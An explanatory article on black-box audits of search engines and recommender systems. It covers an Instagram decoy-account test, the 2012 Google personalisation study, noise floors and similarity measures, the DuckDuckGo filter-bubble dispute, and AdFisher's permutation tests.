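# Black-Box Audits of Search Engines and Recommender Systems, and the Problem of Undisclosed Inputs

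## What a black-box audit is

A black-box audit is a study that infers an algorithm's behaviour from chosen inputs and observed outputs, without access to its code or data. Researchers mostly audit search engines, which rank results for a query, and recommender systems, which fill a feed with posts or videos the user did not specifically request. An input is anything that can change what the algorithm returns, such as the words of a query, a profile field, a location, a device or past behaviour. The auditor varies one or more inputs and compares the outputs. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms. The number published each year rose from fewer than five before 2017 to more than thirty in both 2023 and 2024. Sixty-seven of the audits examined Google Search.

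Platforms do not publish everything their algorithms take into account. An undisclosed input is one that a platform uses without telling outsiders that it does, or how. An auditor who does not know about the input may attribute its effect to something else.

### One new Instagram account

In November 2026 the reporter Harrison Dupré carried out a very small audit of this kind, using a single decoy account to check claims in a watchdog's report, the Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026). The group had opened a new Instagram account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. In less than an hour, antisemitic posts filled nearly the whole feed. Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that the report contained "both factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations" and that the prevalence of hateful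 conduct on its platforms had stayed level since 2025. Harrison Dupré (2026) published that reply in *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, on the news site Futurism, and judged from the quick check that the group's claims appeared accurate.

A week later, Harrison Dupré (2026) ran a fuller test, described in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*. The reporter registered a new account and searched for terms such as "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism". The first results were mixed, with a travel video about beautiful synagogues alongside conspiracy memes and quotations from Henry Ford. The reporter tapped on some of the posts and scrolled through a handful of accounts that shared antisemitic material, but did not like any posts or follow any accounts. Within 20 minutes, antisemitic conspiracy theories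 had reached the home feed, and the same searches returned almost only bigoted and conspiratorial posts. Within an hour of the account's creation, such material filled the feed, and by the end of the day the feed included posts praising Nazi book burning.

Harrison Dupré writes near the top of the article that "all I did was search". The tapping and scrolling, which are also inputs, appear several paragraphs later.

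A test with one account can show that something happens at all. At least one input configuration (the combination of input values set up for one account or one query) takes a new Instagram account from a few neutral searches to a feed of Nazi propaganda within an hour. Meta did not deny this in its reply to the second article. It objected that opening an account to engage with certain content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case", which concerns how often real people end up with such a feed. The prevalence figure in Meta's earlier reply also concerns frequency. Hateful posts could make up a small and steady share of everything people view on Instagram and still make up most of what a few accounts see.

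The cause is harder to establish. The reporter had no control account, meaning an account configured identically to the test account, which would have shown how much two feeds differ when their inputs are the same. No account searched for "cathedral" or "football", or skipped the search, and then tapped on whatever looked conspiratorial. The searches, the taps or the minutes of scrolling may therefore have produced the feed. Perhaps the taps mattered only because the searches came first, which would be an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The phone, the city and the week could also have played a part. The Nexus Project got much the same feed from a different account, which makes a fluke less likely, but its staff also searched first and watched afterwards, so its test can't separate these causes either. There is little earlier research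 to compare the two tests with, since Urman and colleagues found only two audits that covered Instagram.

### From landlords to platforms

Social scientists faced this problem long before feeds existed. A landlord could have many possible reasons for turning away one Black applicant. To get around this, economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s. In an audit study, matched applicants who differ, as far as possible, only in race approach many landlords.

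Researchers later did the same with employers. In these audits, they write two résumés with equal education and experience, one under the name "Emily" and the other under "Lakisha", and toss a coin to decide which employer gets which. The coin toss is a form of random assignment, which in audits of algorithms means deciding by chance which accounts receive which value of the input being tested. Random assignment breaks the link between that input and confounders, which are other inputs that vary with it, so that their effects can't be told apart from its own. If researchers sent all the "Lakisha" résumés to banks and all the "Emily" ones to bakeries, the employer's trade would be a confounder.

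Some audit studies hire people, called testers, to apply in person. Testers can detect face-to-face discrimination, which written applications cannot, but any two testers differ in more than race, and a tester who expects hostility may subtly provoke it. Written applications avoid both problems, but critics point out that a name can suggest social class as well as race, so an employer may be reacting to something the researchers did not mean to vary.

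*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 studies, credits it with the first overview of the field's methods and defines an algorithm audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". This definition includes both black-box audits and studies in which researchers read the code.

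Housing audits sampled many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, and no single landlord mattered much. When researchers turned from landlords to platforms, Google's share of searches was as high as 98% in some countries, so auditing search engines there meant, in practice, auditing Google. Sandvig and colleagues expected platform audits to resemble investigative reporting on a large company.

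They also considered what a single trial can show. In 2010 the economist Benjamin Edelman had found by trial and error that Google always put its own service, Google Health, first for health-related keywords. One person could discover this because the rule applied to every searcher. When a system tailors its output to the user, one person's results give little idea of what others see, and an odd recommendation "might occur for any number of reasons".

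### Five designs

In a code audit, researchers obtain the program and read it. The precedent Sandvig and colleagues had in mind was SABRE, an American Airlines booking system that listed flights from many airlines but ranked them to favour American's own. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) notes that a reviewer with the full source code can see which input variables the system uses and how. But companies guard their code, and publishing it can help spammers. The forum site Reddit opened most of its code but kept one anti-spam component secret for that reason. Even though Reddit's ranking code was public, expert programmers disagreed publicly about what it did, because much of an algorithm's behaviour depends on the data it runs on.

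Code audits are still rare. Urman and colleagues found only one among their 176 studies, and it examined news apps. But code audits could help explain why a system behaves as it does. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) argue in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that black-box methods can show how a system behaves but not why.

A noninvasive user audit gathers information from a platform's existing users without intervening on the platform. Researchers may run a survey or ask for data donation, in which users share their own platform records. The people and their histories are real, and the researchers are unlikely to break the platform's terms of service. But the researchers don't assign anything at random, so if poorer users get worse search results, the reason could be their income, their neighbourhood, their phones or what they search for. The sample must also include enough people from the groups being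 studied. In surveys, people may also misremember what they did or be too embarrassed to report it accurately, and some surveys have error rates as high as 50% when researchers compare the answers with actual behaviour.

A scraping audit uses a script to send requests and save the answers. In 2014 a journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count the micro-genres into which Netflix sorted its films, and found 76,897. On a search engine, the script submits a list of searches called the query set. Scraping suits information that a platform shows to everybody. It is weaker on what particular users see, because the script does not act like a user and the basic design has no random assignment. It also carried legal risk in the United States, where a computer-fraud law bans unauthorised access. One member of the 2014 team had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.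 The legal risk has since eased. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) cites a later court decision that allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service for research.

A sock puppet is an account that researchers run, usually through software, to stand in for a user. Of the audit methods, this one most closely resembles the résumé study. The researchers decide what each account declares and does, can assign those values at random, and can give an account a trait that real people hesitate to discuss, such as poverty or an HIV diagnosis. The method involves deception, since the audit feeds false data to the platform. According to *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, researchers also cannot tell whether an effect found with puppets holds outside the experiment unless they compare it with real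 users. Morosini and colleagues add that puppets on fixed scripts tend to behave flatly and predictably.

A crowdsourced audit replaces the software with people, paid or volunteer, who do set tasks and report the results. Researchers might pay people around the world to run the same search, which varies location without deception. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising of the five designs, partly because a person at a keyboard was unlikely to violate the computer-fraud law. But this design costs more, and the helpers' own accounts have histories that the auditor cannot fully see or reset.

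Of the 176 studies that Urman and colleagues reviewed, 87 scraped without modelling any particular user, 48 scraped while imitating users with specific characteristics (usually with sock puppets), and 32 used crowdsourcing.

### Signals, history and what the platform makes of them

The Instagram test is easier to take apart with a simple model, which Morosini and colleagues set out in their study of X. Each account has a set of signals, S: user attributes that the platform can see or infer, such as a declared age or a location guessed from an internet address. It also has an interaction history, H, the record of what the account was shown and how it responded. The recommendation algorithm, A, is an unknown rule that takes both and returns a probability distribution, D, over all the content items, Z, that it could show next:

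A : (S, H) → D(Z)

The platform draws a post from that distribution, the user taps it or scrolls past, and the pair (post, response) is added to the history before the next draw. The auditor then summarises the whole sequence as a number, such as the share of posts that were antisemitic. Personalisation is the part of the difference between accounts' outputs that depends on who the user is or what the user has done.

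Because the outputs are probabilistic, two accounts with the same signals and history can still receive different posts. Auditors call the difference between the outputs of two identically configured accounts the noise floor, and they treat a difference as an effect only if it is larger than that.

The platform gets the inputs to A in different ways. Users declare some of them, such as their age at sign-up. The platform observes others, such as how long a video stays on the screen. It infers still others, such as an interest in football from an evening of football clips. These categories overlap, because a platform may also estimate the age of someone who gave a false one.

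Some inputs of every kind are public. Meta publishes "system cards" that describe its ranking systems in plain language. *Instagram Search AI system*, updated in March 2025, lists the searcher's age, which is usually a declared input, and device type, which is an observed one. *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists how much time a viewer has spent on an author over the past 84 days, how many videos the viewer watched with the sound on in a week, and which parts of the app the viewer visited before the current post. It also mentions the viewer's interests but doesn't explain how the system determines them.

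Meta's system cards are selective by design. According to *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023), the company uses thousands of signals across Facebook and Instagram, while each card covers only the ten most important prediction models. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the company was releasing categories covering the vast majority of the signals that rank posts from a user's own network on Facebook. He added that Meta would withhold signals that could help people evade its defences against harmful content, which are the signals an auditor of hateful posts would most want to know about.

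A listed signal can also be partly undisclosed. The Instagram cards list device type but not the direction or size of its effect. The 1984 rule for airline booking systems required disclosure of the weights as well.

These cards suggest a different reading of the Instagram test from the one in its headline. The card for recommended posts lists time spent on an author, but not the words of a user's searches, and the reporter did scroll through the accounts of people who posted antisemitic material. This makes the scrolling a slightly more likely cause than the searches, but only slightly, because the card covers ten models and the others may use inputs it doesn't list.

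### Why a recommender is harder to probe than a classifier

A fixed classifier, such as a spam filter that nobody retrains, is easy to test repeatedly. An auditor can submit a message, change one word, submit it again, and attribute any change in the verdict to that word. Earlier submissions don't affect the filter, so the auditor can return to the same starting point as often as the study requires.

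Every post that a recommender shows, and every response to it, enters the history that shapes the next post. Morosini and colleagues note that the auditor cannot rerun the algorithm with one input changed, and can observe only the paths that actual accounts take. If an account sees one of two possible posts at each step and either taps it or scrolls past, each step has four possible outcomes. After twenty steps there are 4²⁰ possible histories, about 1.1 trillion, which is too many for any audit to try. When the reporter repeated the same searches, the results were mixed at first and almost uniformly hateful later. The history had changed in between, but without a control account nobody can say how much of the difference came from that.

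Other people's behaviour is also an input. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which users' choices train a recommender, whose outputs then influence their next choices. Meta lists among the inputs to Instagram's search how often people in the same country who ran the same search clicked on a given result. An auditor can at best observe that input, not set it. If many of the people who search Instagram for "synagogue" click on conspiracy videos, a brand-new account that runs the same search may be shown those videos too. The system also changes while auditors are studying it. Meta warns in its cards that models and signals change frequently, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) counts low reproducibility and short-lived results among the weaknesses of current audits.

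To settle the Instagram question, an auditor could register forty accounts in the same hour, on the same kind of phone, and randomly assign ten to each of four groups. One group would search for terms about Judaism and tap on conspiracy posts, one would only search, one would only tap, and one would do neither. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the searches from that of the taps and show any interaction between them. But an account can tap on a conspiracy post only when Instagram shows it one. Accounts that were shown more of these posts would tap more often, so the number of taps, which the auditor meant to control, would depend partly on the algorithm under audit.

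## Google Search, 2012: paired accounts and the measurement of noise

Auditing a search engine avoids part of this difficulty, because a script can submit the same queries in the same order whatever results come back. The auditor therefore keeps control of what each account does. In the autumn of 2012, a team based mostly at Northeastern University in Boston used this control to find out how much Google Search personalised its results and which facts about a user affected them.

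Many people at the time worried about the "filter bubble", the writer Eli Pariser's term for people seeing only what an algorithm expects them to want. In one of his examples, from the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests and others got links to travel agencies. Google had personalised results for everyone, including people without an account, since 2009. In a 2011 blog post it named language, location, past searches and contacts on Google+ (then its social network) as inputs, but did not explain how much each one counted. Comparing two people's results can't show this, because part of any difference may be noise. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues therefore measured the noise first.

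### Why identical searches differ

The team identified five sources of noise and took a precaution against each.

| Source of noise | Why results differ | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Index updates | Google constantly adds and changes pages | All accounts submit a query at the same moment |
| Data centres | Copies of the index in different places are not always in step | All queries go to one fixed Google address |
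| Location | Google guesses the searcher's location from the internet address | All queries come from one subnet, a block of neighbouring addresses |
| Carry-over | The previous search influences the next one | Accounts wait 11 minutes between queries |
| A/B tests | Google shows some users altered results to see what they click | A duplicate account measures the noise that remains |

The 11-minute wait between queries came from an experiment. One browser searched for "test", waited, and then searched for "touring", while another searched only for "touring". When the wait was shorter than ten minutes, the two lists for "touring" shared on average only seven of ten results, because Google had mixed in pages about Turing tests. After ten minutes the difference disappeared. Other pairs of queries behaved the same way. A search from Boston for "urban outfitters", straight after one for "hawaii",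 returned pages about the clothing chain in Hawaii as well as its Boston shop. At 11 minutes each, 120 queries take 22 hours, so an account could get through the team's list only once a day.

The team used a control account mainly because of A/B tests, which are harder to deal with because an outsider can't switch them off or see who is in one. To test the effect of gender, the team opened four accounts: one male, one female, one "other" and a second female account as the control. The difference between the two female accounts' results gave the noise floor. A control account also picks up noise from causes nobody has thought of, which the other four precautions cannot do.

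### Jaccard index and edit distance

The team compared pages of results with two measures. The Jaccard index captures which results appear. It is the number of results on both lists divided by the number of different results on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one account receives pages a, b, c, d and another receives b, a, c, e. They share three of the five different pages, so the index is 3/5, or 0.6. The index ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. It can be a little deceptive, since two lists of ten that share nine results score only 9/11, or about 0.82. The unshared result on each list adds to the total, which makes 11 different pages.

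Two lists with the same pages in a different order also score 1, so the team needed edit distance as well. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of adjacent items that turns one list into the other. Turning a, b, c, d into b, a, c, e takes two edits, swapping a and b and then replacing d with e.

Both measures give replacing the first result the same weight as replacing the tenth, although people click on the first far more often. They also treat any two different addresses as different results, although the authors acknowledge that the two pages may contain the same information.

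### Two hundred real users

The first experiment measured how much personalisation ordinary people received. Through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the team paid 200 people in the United States $2 each to take part while logged in to their Google accounts. The participants routed their browsers through the team's proxy, a server that passed their requests on to Google, and opened a page that ran 80 searches automatically. For each search, the proxy triggered two scripts that submitted the same query at the same time from new accounts with almost no history. Each query produced three pages of results, one for the participant and two for the controls.

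Across all positions on the page, users' results differed from a control's an average of 11.7 percentage points more often than the controls' results differed from each other. If the controls had disagreed with each other at a hypothetical 10% of positions, the users would have disagreed with them at 21.7%. An auditor with only one control could not have subtracted that 10%, and would have reported nearly twice as much personalisation.

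The first few results changed least. Personalisation also varied widely by query. Searches for shops such as "gap" and "home depot" were among the most personalised, along with "greece" and "human rights", while factual questions such as "what is gout" were among the least.

The 11.7 figure is flawed because it compares users on the unencrypted version of Google with controls on the encrypted one. Google refused encrypted searches that came through a proxy, which the users' searches did. Google disabled some kinds of personalisation on the unencrypted version, so Hannak and colleagues called their figure a lower bound. But the two versions also returned slightly different results to people with no history. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in an extended version of the study under the same title, checked this with three browsers with cleared histories. The average Jaccard index was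 0.998 for two browsers on the encrypted site and 0.95 for one browser on each version.

The authors judged this difference smaller than the noise, which is true of the order of the results but not of which results appeared. Encryption was therefore a confounder, since only the real users searched without it. Part of the 11.7 points may have nothing to do with who those users were, and the figure could be too high as well as too low. Significance tests in the extended version give p-values below 0.0001 at every position on the page, which rules out chance but does not rule out a confounder.

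### Accounts that differ in one feature

In the second experiment, the team tested which inputs were responsible. For each feature, they opened one account for each value of that feature, plus a control account, and ran the same 120 queries from every account each day for a week. Most of the queries came from Google's published list of popular searches for 2011.

Login status and location both made a measurable difference. Accounts logged in to Google received the same results as browsers that refused cookies (small files that let a website recognise a returning browser), but in a slightly different order, about two edits apart on average. Location had the larger effect. Accounts that searched from different US states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91 with the control in Massachusetts, and an average edit distance of 2.12. A search for "pier one", a chain of furnishing shops, returned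 a news story about a store opening when made from California, and a map of nearby shops when made from Massachusetts. The paper describes 0.91 as a difference of about one result per page, but replacing one result in ten gives an index of 0.82, so 0.91 is closer to one replacement on every second page.

No other factor had an effect larger than the noise. The team tried five browsers, four operating systems, three genders and six ages. It also built up histories typical of 20 demographic groups, defined by gender, age, income, education or ethnicity, using audience figures from the analytics firm Quantcast. One set of accounts made 100 searches a day for sites popular with its group. A second set also clicked on those sites in the results, and a third browsed websites where Google could track its visits. None of these histories changed the results of the 120 test queries. The team was surprised,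 and suggested that history might affect results only during the carry-over period of about ten minutes.

These null results are weaker evidence than the positive ones because almost every value was tested with a single account. That account collected 840 pages of results in a week, which made its average more stable, but any peculiarity of the account affected all 840 pages. If Google had placed the male account in a week-long A/B test, the result would have looked like an effect of gender. If it had placed one of the two female accounts in such a test, the noise floor would have risen and might have hidden a real effect. Fixing this problem requires more accounts for each value, not more queries.

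An average over 120 queries can also hide a small effect. If gender changed one result in ten on two of the queries, the average Jaccard index would fall from 1 to about 0.997. In the encryption test, noise alone had lowered it to 0.998.

The team could test only the features it thought of. Hannak and colleagues write that "we cannot claim the absence of personalization", because other inputs might still have an effect. They did not test searches from phones, or with accounts that used Gmail or Google Maps. They also did not vary an account's Google+ contacts, although Google had publicly named these as an input.

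### Locations that nobody had set

The two experiments are hard to reconcile. In the second, which used synthetic accounts, only login and location affected the results. But the 200 users and their controls in the first had all logged in, and all their searches reached Google from the same internet address, so the users should have received much the same results as the controls.

When the authors read through the users' results, they still found a great deal of personalisation by location. People who searched for a chain of shops received results for branches in other parts of the country, although their IP addresses all indicated the same place. Google evidently had another source of location information, which the authors did not identify. One possible source is the general location of past searches, which Google can use when a searcher's present location isn't available, according to its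 current help page *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*. The same page mentions saved home and work addresses. It is unknown whether Google used either input in 2012.

The synthetic accounts could hardly have revealed such an input. The team had tested search history, but only what an account had searched for. Each account had always searched from one place, so its past and present locations were always the same.

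This may explain much of the gap between the experiments, though probably not all of it. The users also had years of activity, compared with a week for the test accounts, and had contacts, emails and saved places that the test accounts lacked. The difference in encryption is another possible cause.

The team found a second hidden input when it rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Only nine of them received results with links to British websites. All nine had internet addresses in the same large block, and they received these links whichever account the team used. The team suspected an error in a database that matches internet addresses to places, and stopped using Amazon's machines.

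The input here was Google's estimate of the machine's location, which the auditor can influence but not set. The team caught the error because web addresses ending in ".co.uk" stand out in American results. If the database had put the nine machines in Maryland instead, the team might have mistaken the difference for noise, or for an effect of whatever feature it was testing with those accounts.

### Bing, and 59 places in America

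The extended study applied the same methods to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The team could find only 100 people with Bing accounts. These users' results differed from those of the controls 15.8 percentage points more often than the controls' results differed from each other. The mismatch in encryption affected only the Google experiment, so the Bing figure is free of that error, though it isn't direct evidence about Google. Login and location were again the only features with a measurable effect. Carry-over did not occur on Bing, so an auditor can't assume that a source of noise on one search engine exists on another.

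Hannák and colleagues also ran the browser and location tests on DuckDuckGo, a search engine whose operator promises not to personalise results, and found almost identical results in all of them. This was a useful check on the method, because strong personalisation on DuckDuckGo would probably have meant that the measurements were wrong.

The most demanding new test examined whether clicking on a site raised its rank. The team gave each of ten accounts a favourite news site, such as Fox News. Every account searched for news 24 times a day and clicked on its favourite whenever a link to it appeared. After 30 days, the favourite ranked no higher, on average, than it did for an account that never clicked. Google might have learned little from the earlier histories, which mixed many shops and websites, but these click histories followed a very simple pattern. The result is therefore better evidence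 that clicks on a site did not raise its rank within a month, at least for news.

Location had the strongest effect in 2012, and Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues studied it separately in *Location, Location, Location* (2015). Google's mobile site asks the browser for its coordinates, so their script could supply any coordinates they chose. To check that Google relied on these, they ran identical searches with the same coordinates from 50 machines across the United States, and 94% of the results were identical. They then submitted 240 queries from 59 places: 22 states, 22 counties in Ohio, and 15 voting districts in one of those counties, about a mile apart on average.

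They also improved the control by sending every query twice from every place at the same moment, instead of using one duplicate account for a whole experiment. This let them measure the noise separately for each combination of query and place. Two identical searches for a local term such as "school" often returned substantially different pages, while results for politicians and controversial topics such as "gay marriage" varied much less. Brand names such as "Starbucks" were less noisy than general words. Maps caused about a quarter of the noise on local queries, usually because one page had a map and its duplicate had none. They found this puzzling, since both searches gave Google the same exact location.

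With the noise subtracted, location changed 18–34% of the results for local queries, and the differences grew with the distance between locations. For politicians and controversial topics, the differences were so close to the noise floor that the researchers hesitated to call them personalisation. Some of the politicians whose results varied more had common names, such as Bill Johnson, so Google may have returned results about different people in different places.

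The noise floor therefore depends on the kind of query and when it is run. An auditor who used the low noise level measured in 2012 as the baseline for "school" searches in 2015 would have mistaken noise for an effect of location.

Kliman-Silver and colleagues also asked whether voting districts with similar populations received similar results. They compared the districts on distance and on 25 demographic features, including income and ethnicity, and found no pattern. They took this to suggest that Google did not use demographics to localise results. But they had only 15 districts, all from one county, so only a strong pattern would have shown up.

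### DuckDuckGo reads the noise

In December 2018 DuckDuckGo, a competitor of Google, published *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"*, an audit without a noise floor. At 9 p.m. Eastern time on a Sunday in June, 87 volunteers in the United States searched Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations", first in a private browsing window, logged out of Google, and then in a normal window. Of the 76 volunteers on desktop computers, 52 received a unique page of results for "gun control" in the private window, 43 for "immigration" and 70 for "vaccinations". DuckDuckGo concluded that Google was tailoring results to individuals and that private browsing offered almost no protection.

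Counting unique pages overstates the variation. DuckDuckGo compared both the order of the links and the news and video boxes, so swapping two links was enough to make a page unique. The links that two randomly chosen volunteers received for "gun control" had an average edit distance of 2.89.

DuckDuckGo considered other explanations. Its volunteers all searched at the same time, which roughly controlled for updates to the index, though people typing three searches by hand soon drift apart. DuckDuckGo replaced links to local websites with a placeholder, which removed the most obvious effect of location but not any effect on the order of national websites. It argued that if Google were running tests, most people would have seen the same page and a few would have seen something slightly different. It did not control for differences between data centres. The volunteers' searches probably went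 to several of them, whereas the 2012 team had sent every query to one address.

Above all, nobody ran the same search at the same time in two identical browsers. The nearest thing to a control is the comparison between each volunteer's two windows, whose results were 1.03 edits apart for "gun control". Results did vary more between people than between one person's windows. DuckDuckGo attributed this to Google still recognising the volunteers in private windows, from their internet addresses and the technical details of their browsers. But a private window leaves the searcher's town, device and route to a data centre unchanged too, so those inputs could have produced the same numbers.

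Google replied that the study rested on "the assumption that any difference in search results are based on personalization", as Search Engine Journal reported. In a series of posts that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, the company attributed most differences to location, language, data centres, time and device. Hannak and colleagues had included three of these five in their table of noise five years earlier. Google also suggested that doubters compare a private window with a normal one. Like DuckDuckGo's test, this comparison can't separate the effect of an account from noise because it lacks a duplicate search.

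The news boxes offer one way to choose between the two explanations. DuckDuckGo counted six versions of the box for "immigration" and treated the variation as part of the filter bubble, while Google said it never personalised that part of the page. The extended Northeastern study supports Google on this point. When paired accounts both received a news box, the links in the two boxes were almost always identical, even if the accounts differed in location, login or search history. Those measurements were five years old by 2018, but they make it more likely that the six versions reflected fast-changing news than the volunteers' personal data. DuckDuckGo's data can't settle which explanation is right for the ordinary links.

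The dispute was partly about what counts as personalisation. Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating 'filter bubble'* pointed out that Google does not count location. Hannak and colleagues did, and location was the strongest effect they found. Google could therefore truthfully say that it rarely personalised rankings, even though people in different cities received different pages.

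In an internal draft blog post written a month before the dispute, Google said that personalisation "only rarely happens as part of the ranking process" (Gomes and Sullivan, 2023, an exhibit in the US antitrust case against Google). As examples of when it does happen, the draft says Google might move up a video service that someone often uses to watch films, or list a film's showtimes higher for someone who has already watched the trailer. This is weaker evidence than most internal documents, because Google wrote the draft for publication and hoped it would improve the company's image. But the examples are specific, and both are interaction effects, in which a user's history affects the results of searches about films and perhaps not of others. None of the 12 query categories in the 2012 audit was about films.

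### Google's personalisation in 2026

Google's account of its inputs has changed since the 2012 audit. In 2018 it said that it did not personalise search results using demographic profiles. Its current help page lists age, gender, home and work addresses and past activity among the account information that can be used to personalise recommendations in its search services. Someone who often searches for tennis, for example, will see tennis results prioritised. The 2012 audit found no effect of gender, age or search history. The page doesn't make clear whether that has changed for ordinary web results, because it covers Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News as well as Search, and does not specify which service uses which input.

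The number of inputs has grown fastest in AI Mode, the part of Google Search in which an AI model writes the answer. In January 2026, Google began letting users connect their Gmail and Google Photos accounts to it (Bloomberg, *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email*, 2026). In November it added Google Wallet and said Google Drive and the Gemini chatbot would follow (Stein, *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*, 2026). Users have to opt in. To imitate a user who has done so, an auditor now needs an account with a believable inbox, photo album and spending record, and each of these can take far more values than the gender field of 2012.

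According to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026), Google is also tailoring AI Mode and AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary results, to a user's recent searches, so that someone planning a trip can pick up where they left off in a new conversation. An 11-minute wait may no longer be enough to prevent carry-over, so the old precautions need new measurements. A Jaccard index of links also cannot detect a change in the wording of an answer.

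Other changes make an auditor's work easier. Android Authority reported that Google is separating the setting that saves a user's search history from the one that personalises results. An auditor could build up the same history in two accounts and turn on personalisation in only one, to isolate what Google does with the history. A notice at the bottom of the page now shows whether results are personalised. Google says it does not personalise results when it has too little information about an account, so a test with new accounts may find no effect only because the accounts are too new.

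Where results are personalised, a link marked "Try without" reloads them without personalisation. The reloaded page still depends on location, language, device and current searches, which Google does not count as personalisation. It also arrives a few seconds after the first page, so an auditor would still need a duplicate account reloading at the same moment to measure how much of the change was noise.

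## Google's ads, 2014–2015: random assignment and the search for the responsible input

The 2012 audit of Google Search mostly used one account for each value of an input. In 2014 and 2015, two groups of researchers used random assignment and many more accounts to audit Google's ads. One group, centred on Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether the ads depended on a particular fact about a user. The other, at Columbia University, tried to find which of several hundred emails or websites had triggered a given ad.

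### Data use as cause and effect

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, started from a problem in computer security. Engineers who build a system that holds secrets want to prove that the secrets can't influence what outsiders see. They call this property noninterference. Let h be a sensitive input, such as visits to medical websites, let l stand for all the other inputs, and let Q(h, l) be the probability distribution of the ads that a browser receives. The system uses h if, for some fixed l, two values of h give different distributions:

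Q(h₁, l) ≠ Q(h₂, l)

Experimental scientists define an effect in the same way. A drug affects the survival of mice if changing only the dose changes the probability that they survive. Tschantz and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent. Whether a black box uses a piece of data is therefore a causal question, and an auditor can answer it as a drug researcher would, by treating a randomly chosen half of the subjects and comparing the halves.

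Tschantz and colleagues also proved that no black-box method can detect data use without some risk of a false alarm. Whatever ads the auditor records, a system that ignored its inputs might have produced the same ones by chance, though this is less likely when the auditor uses more accounts.

Another difficulty is that l includes the bids advertisers send to Google, which an outsider can neither see nor hold fixed. Tschantz and colleagues dealt with this by treating Google and its advertisers as a single system, so that the bids became part of its internal workings. This makes the experiment possible, but a positive result shows only that the combined system uses the data, not that Google does.

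### Browsers that affect one another

Many standard statistical tests assume that an experiment's subjects are independent of each other. Accounts on one platform may not be independent, because they draw their ads from the same pool and the same advertisers' budgets pay for those ads.

Tschantz and colleagues tested whether browsers running at the same time affect the ads each one receives. They sent a fresh browser to car websites and then collected the text ads that Google showed it on the *Times of India* site. In half of the rounds the browser ran alone, and in the other half seven more browsers collected ads from the same page at the same time. The browsers shared no cookies or stored files. In all four repetitions, the browser received more distinct ads when it ran alone, with 37 against 25 in the first and 57 against 52 in the last.

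Ads from a single browser are not independent either. When two browsers each reloaded a *Chicago Tribune* page 200 times, both received certain kinds of ads for a while and then other kinds. Fifty ads from one browser therefore carry much less information than one ad from each of fifty browsers.

### Ten browsers and 252 splits

A permutation test doesn't need independence. Suppose an auditor starts ten identical browsers, chooses five at random to visit car websites, leaves the other five idle, and counts the car ads that each one then receives. Five browsers out of ten can be chosen in

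10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

ways. If the visits have no effect, each browser would have received the same ads whichever group it had joined. The auditor can therefore keep the ten counts as they are, regroup them in all 252 ways, and see how many groupings give a difference at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the visits did nothing.

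Suppose the five treated browsers received 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 car ads, and the five idle ones received 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0. Of the 252 ways to split the ten browsers into two groups of five, only this one gives the first group as many as 38 ads, so the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. If the treated browser with 6 ads had received 3, and the idle browser with 3 had received 6, the treated total would be 35. Two splits reach 35 or more, so the p-value would rise to 2/252, or about 0.008. If the test measures only how much the groups differ, and not which one received more car ads, its smallest possible p-value is also 2/252, because swapping the groups leaves the measure unchanged.

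The test allows the browsers to influence one another to any degree. If the treatment has no effect, the ten counts already reflect that influence, and chance determines only which browsers are in which group. The test does require that the groups be chosen at random and that the browsers be interchangeable beforehand.

The 2012 gender test used too few accounts to produce a statistically significant result. It compared one male account with two female ones. Even if gender had been randomly assigned, there would have been only three ways to choose the male account, so the p-value could not have been lower than 1/3.

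Tschantz and colleagues ran the car experiment 20 times with ten browsers. They found a significant difference (a p-value below 0.05) in 18 runs when they counted ads with car-related keywords, but in none with a cruder measure that recorded only whether a browser had seen any such ad. The chi-squared test, a standard test that here treated every ad as a separate observation, gave a significant difference in all 20.

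They then repeated the experiment without sending any browser to the car sites, so there was no effect to detect. In 20 runs, each permutation test gave one false positive, as expected at a 5% threshold, while the chi-squared test gave 12.

### Rehab ads and an empty settings page

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) describes AdFisher, a tool for running experiments on browsers. The team's hardware could run only ten browsers at once, too few to detect a subtle effect, so AdFisher runs blocks of ten one after another. Its permutation test regroups browsers only within their own block, so it never compares a browser from Monday with one from Tuesday.

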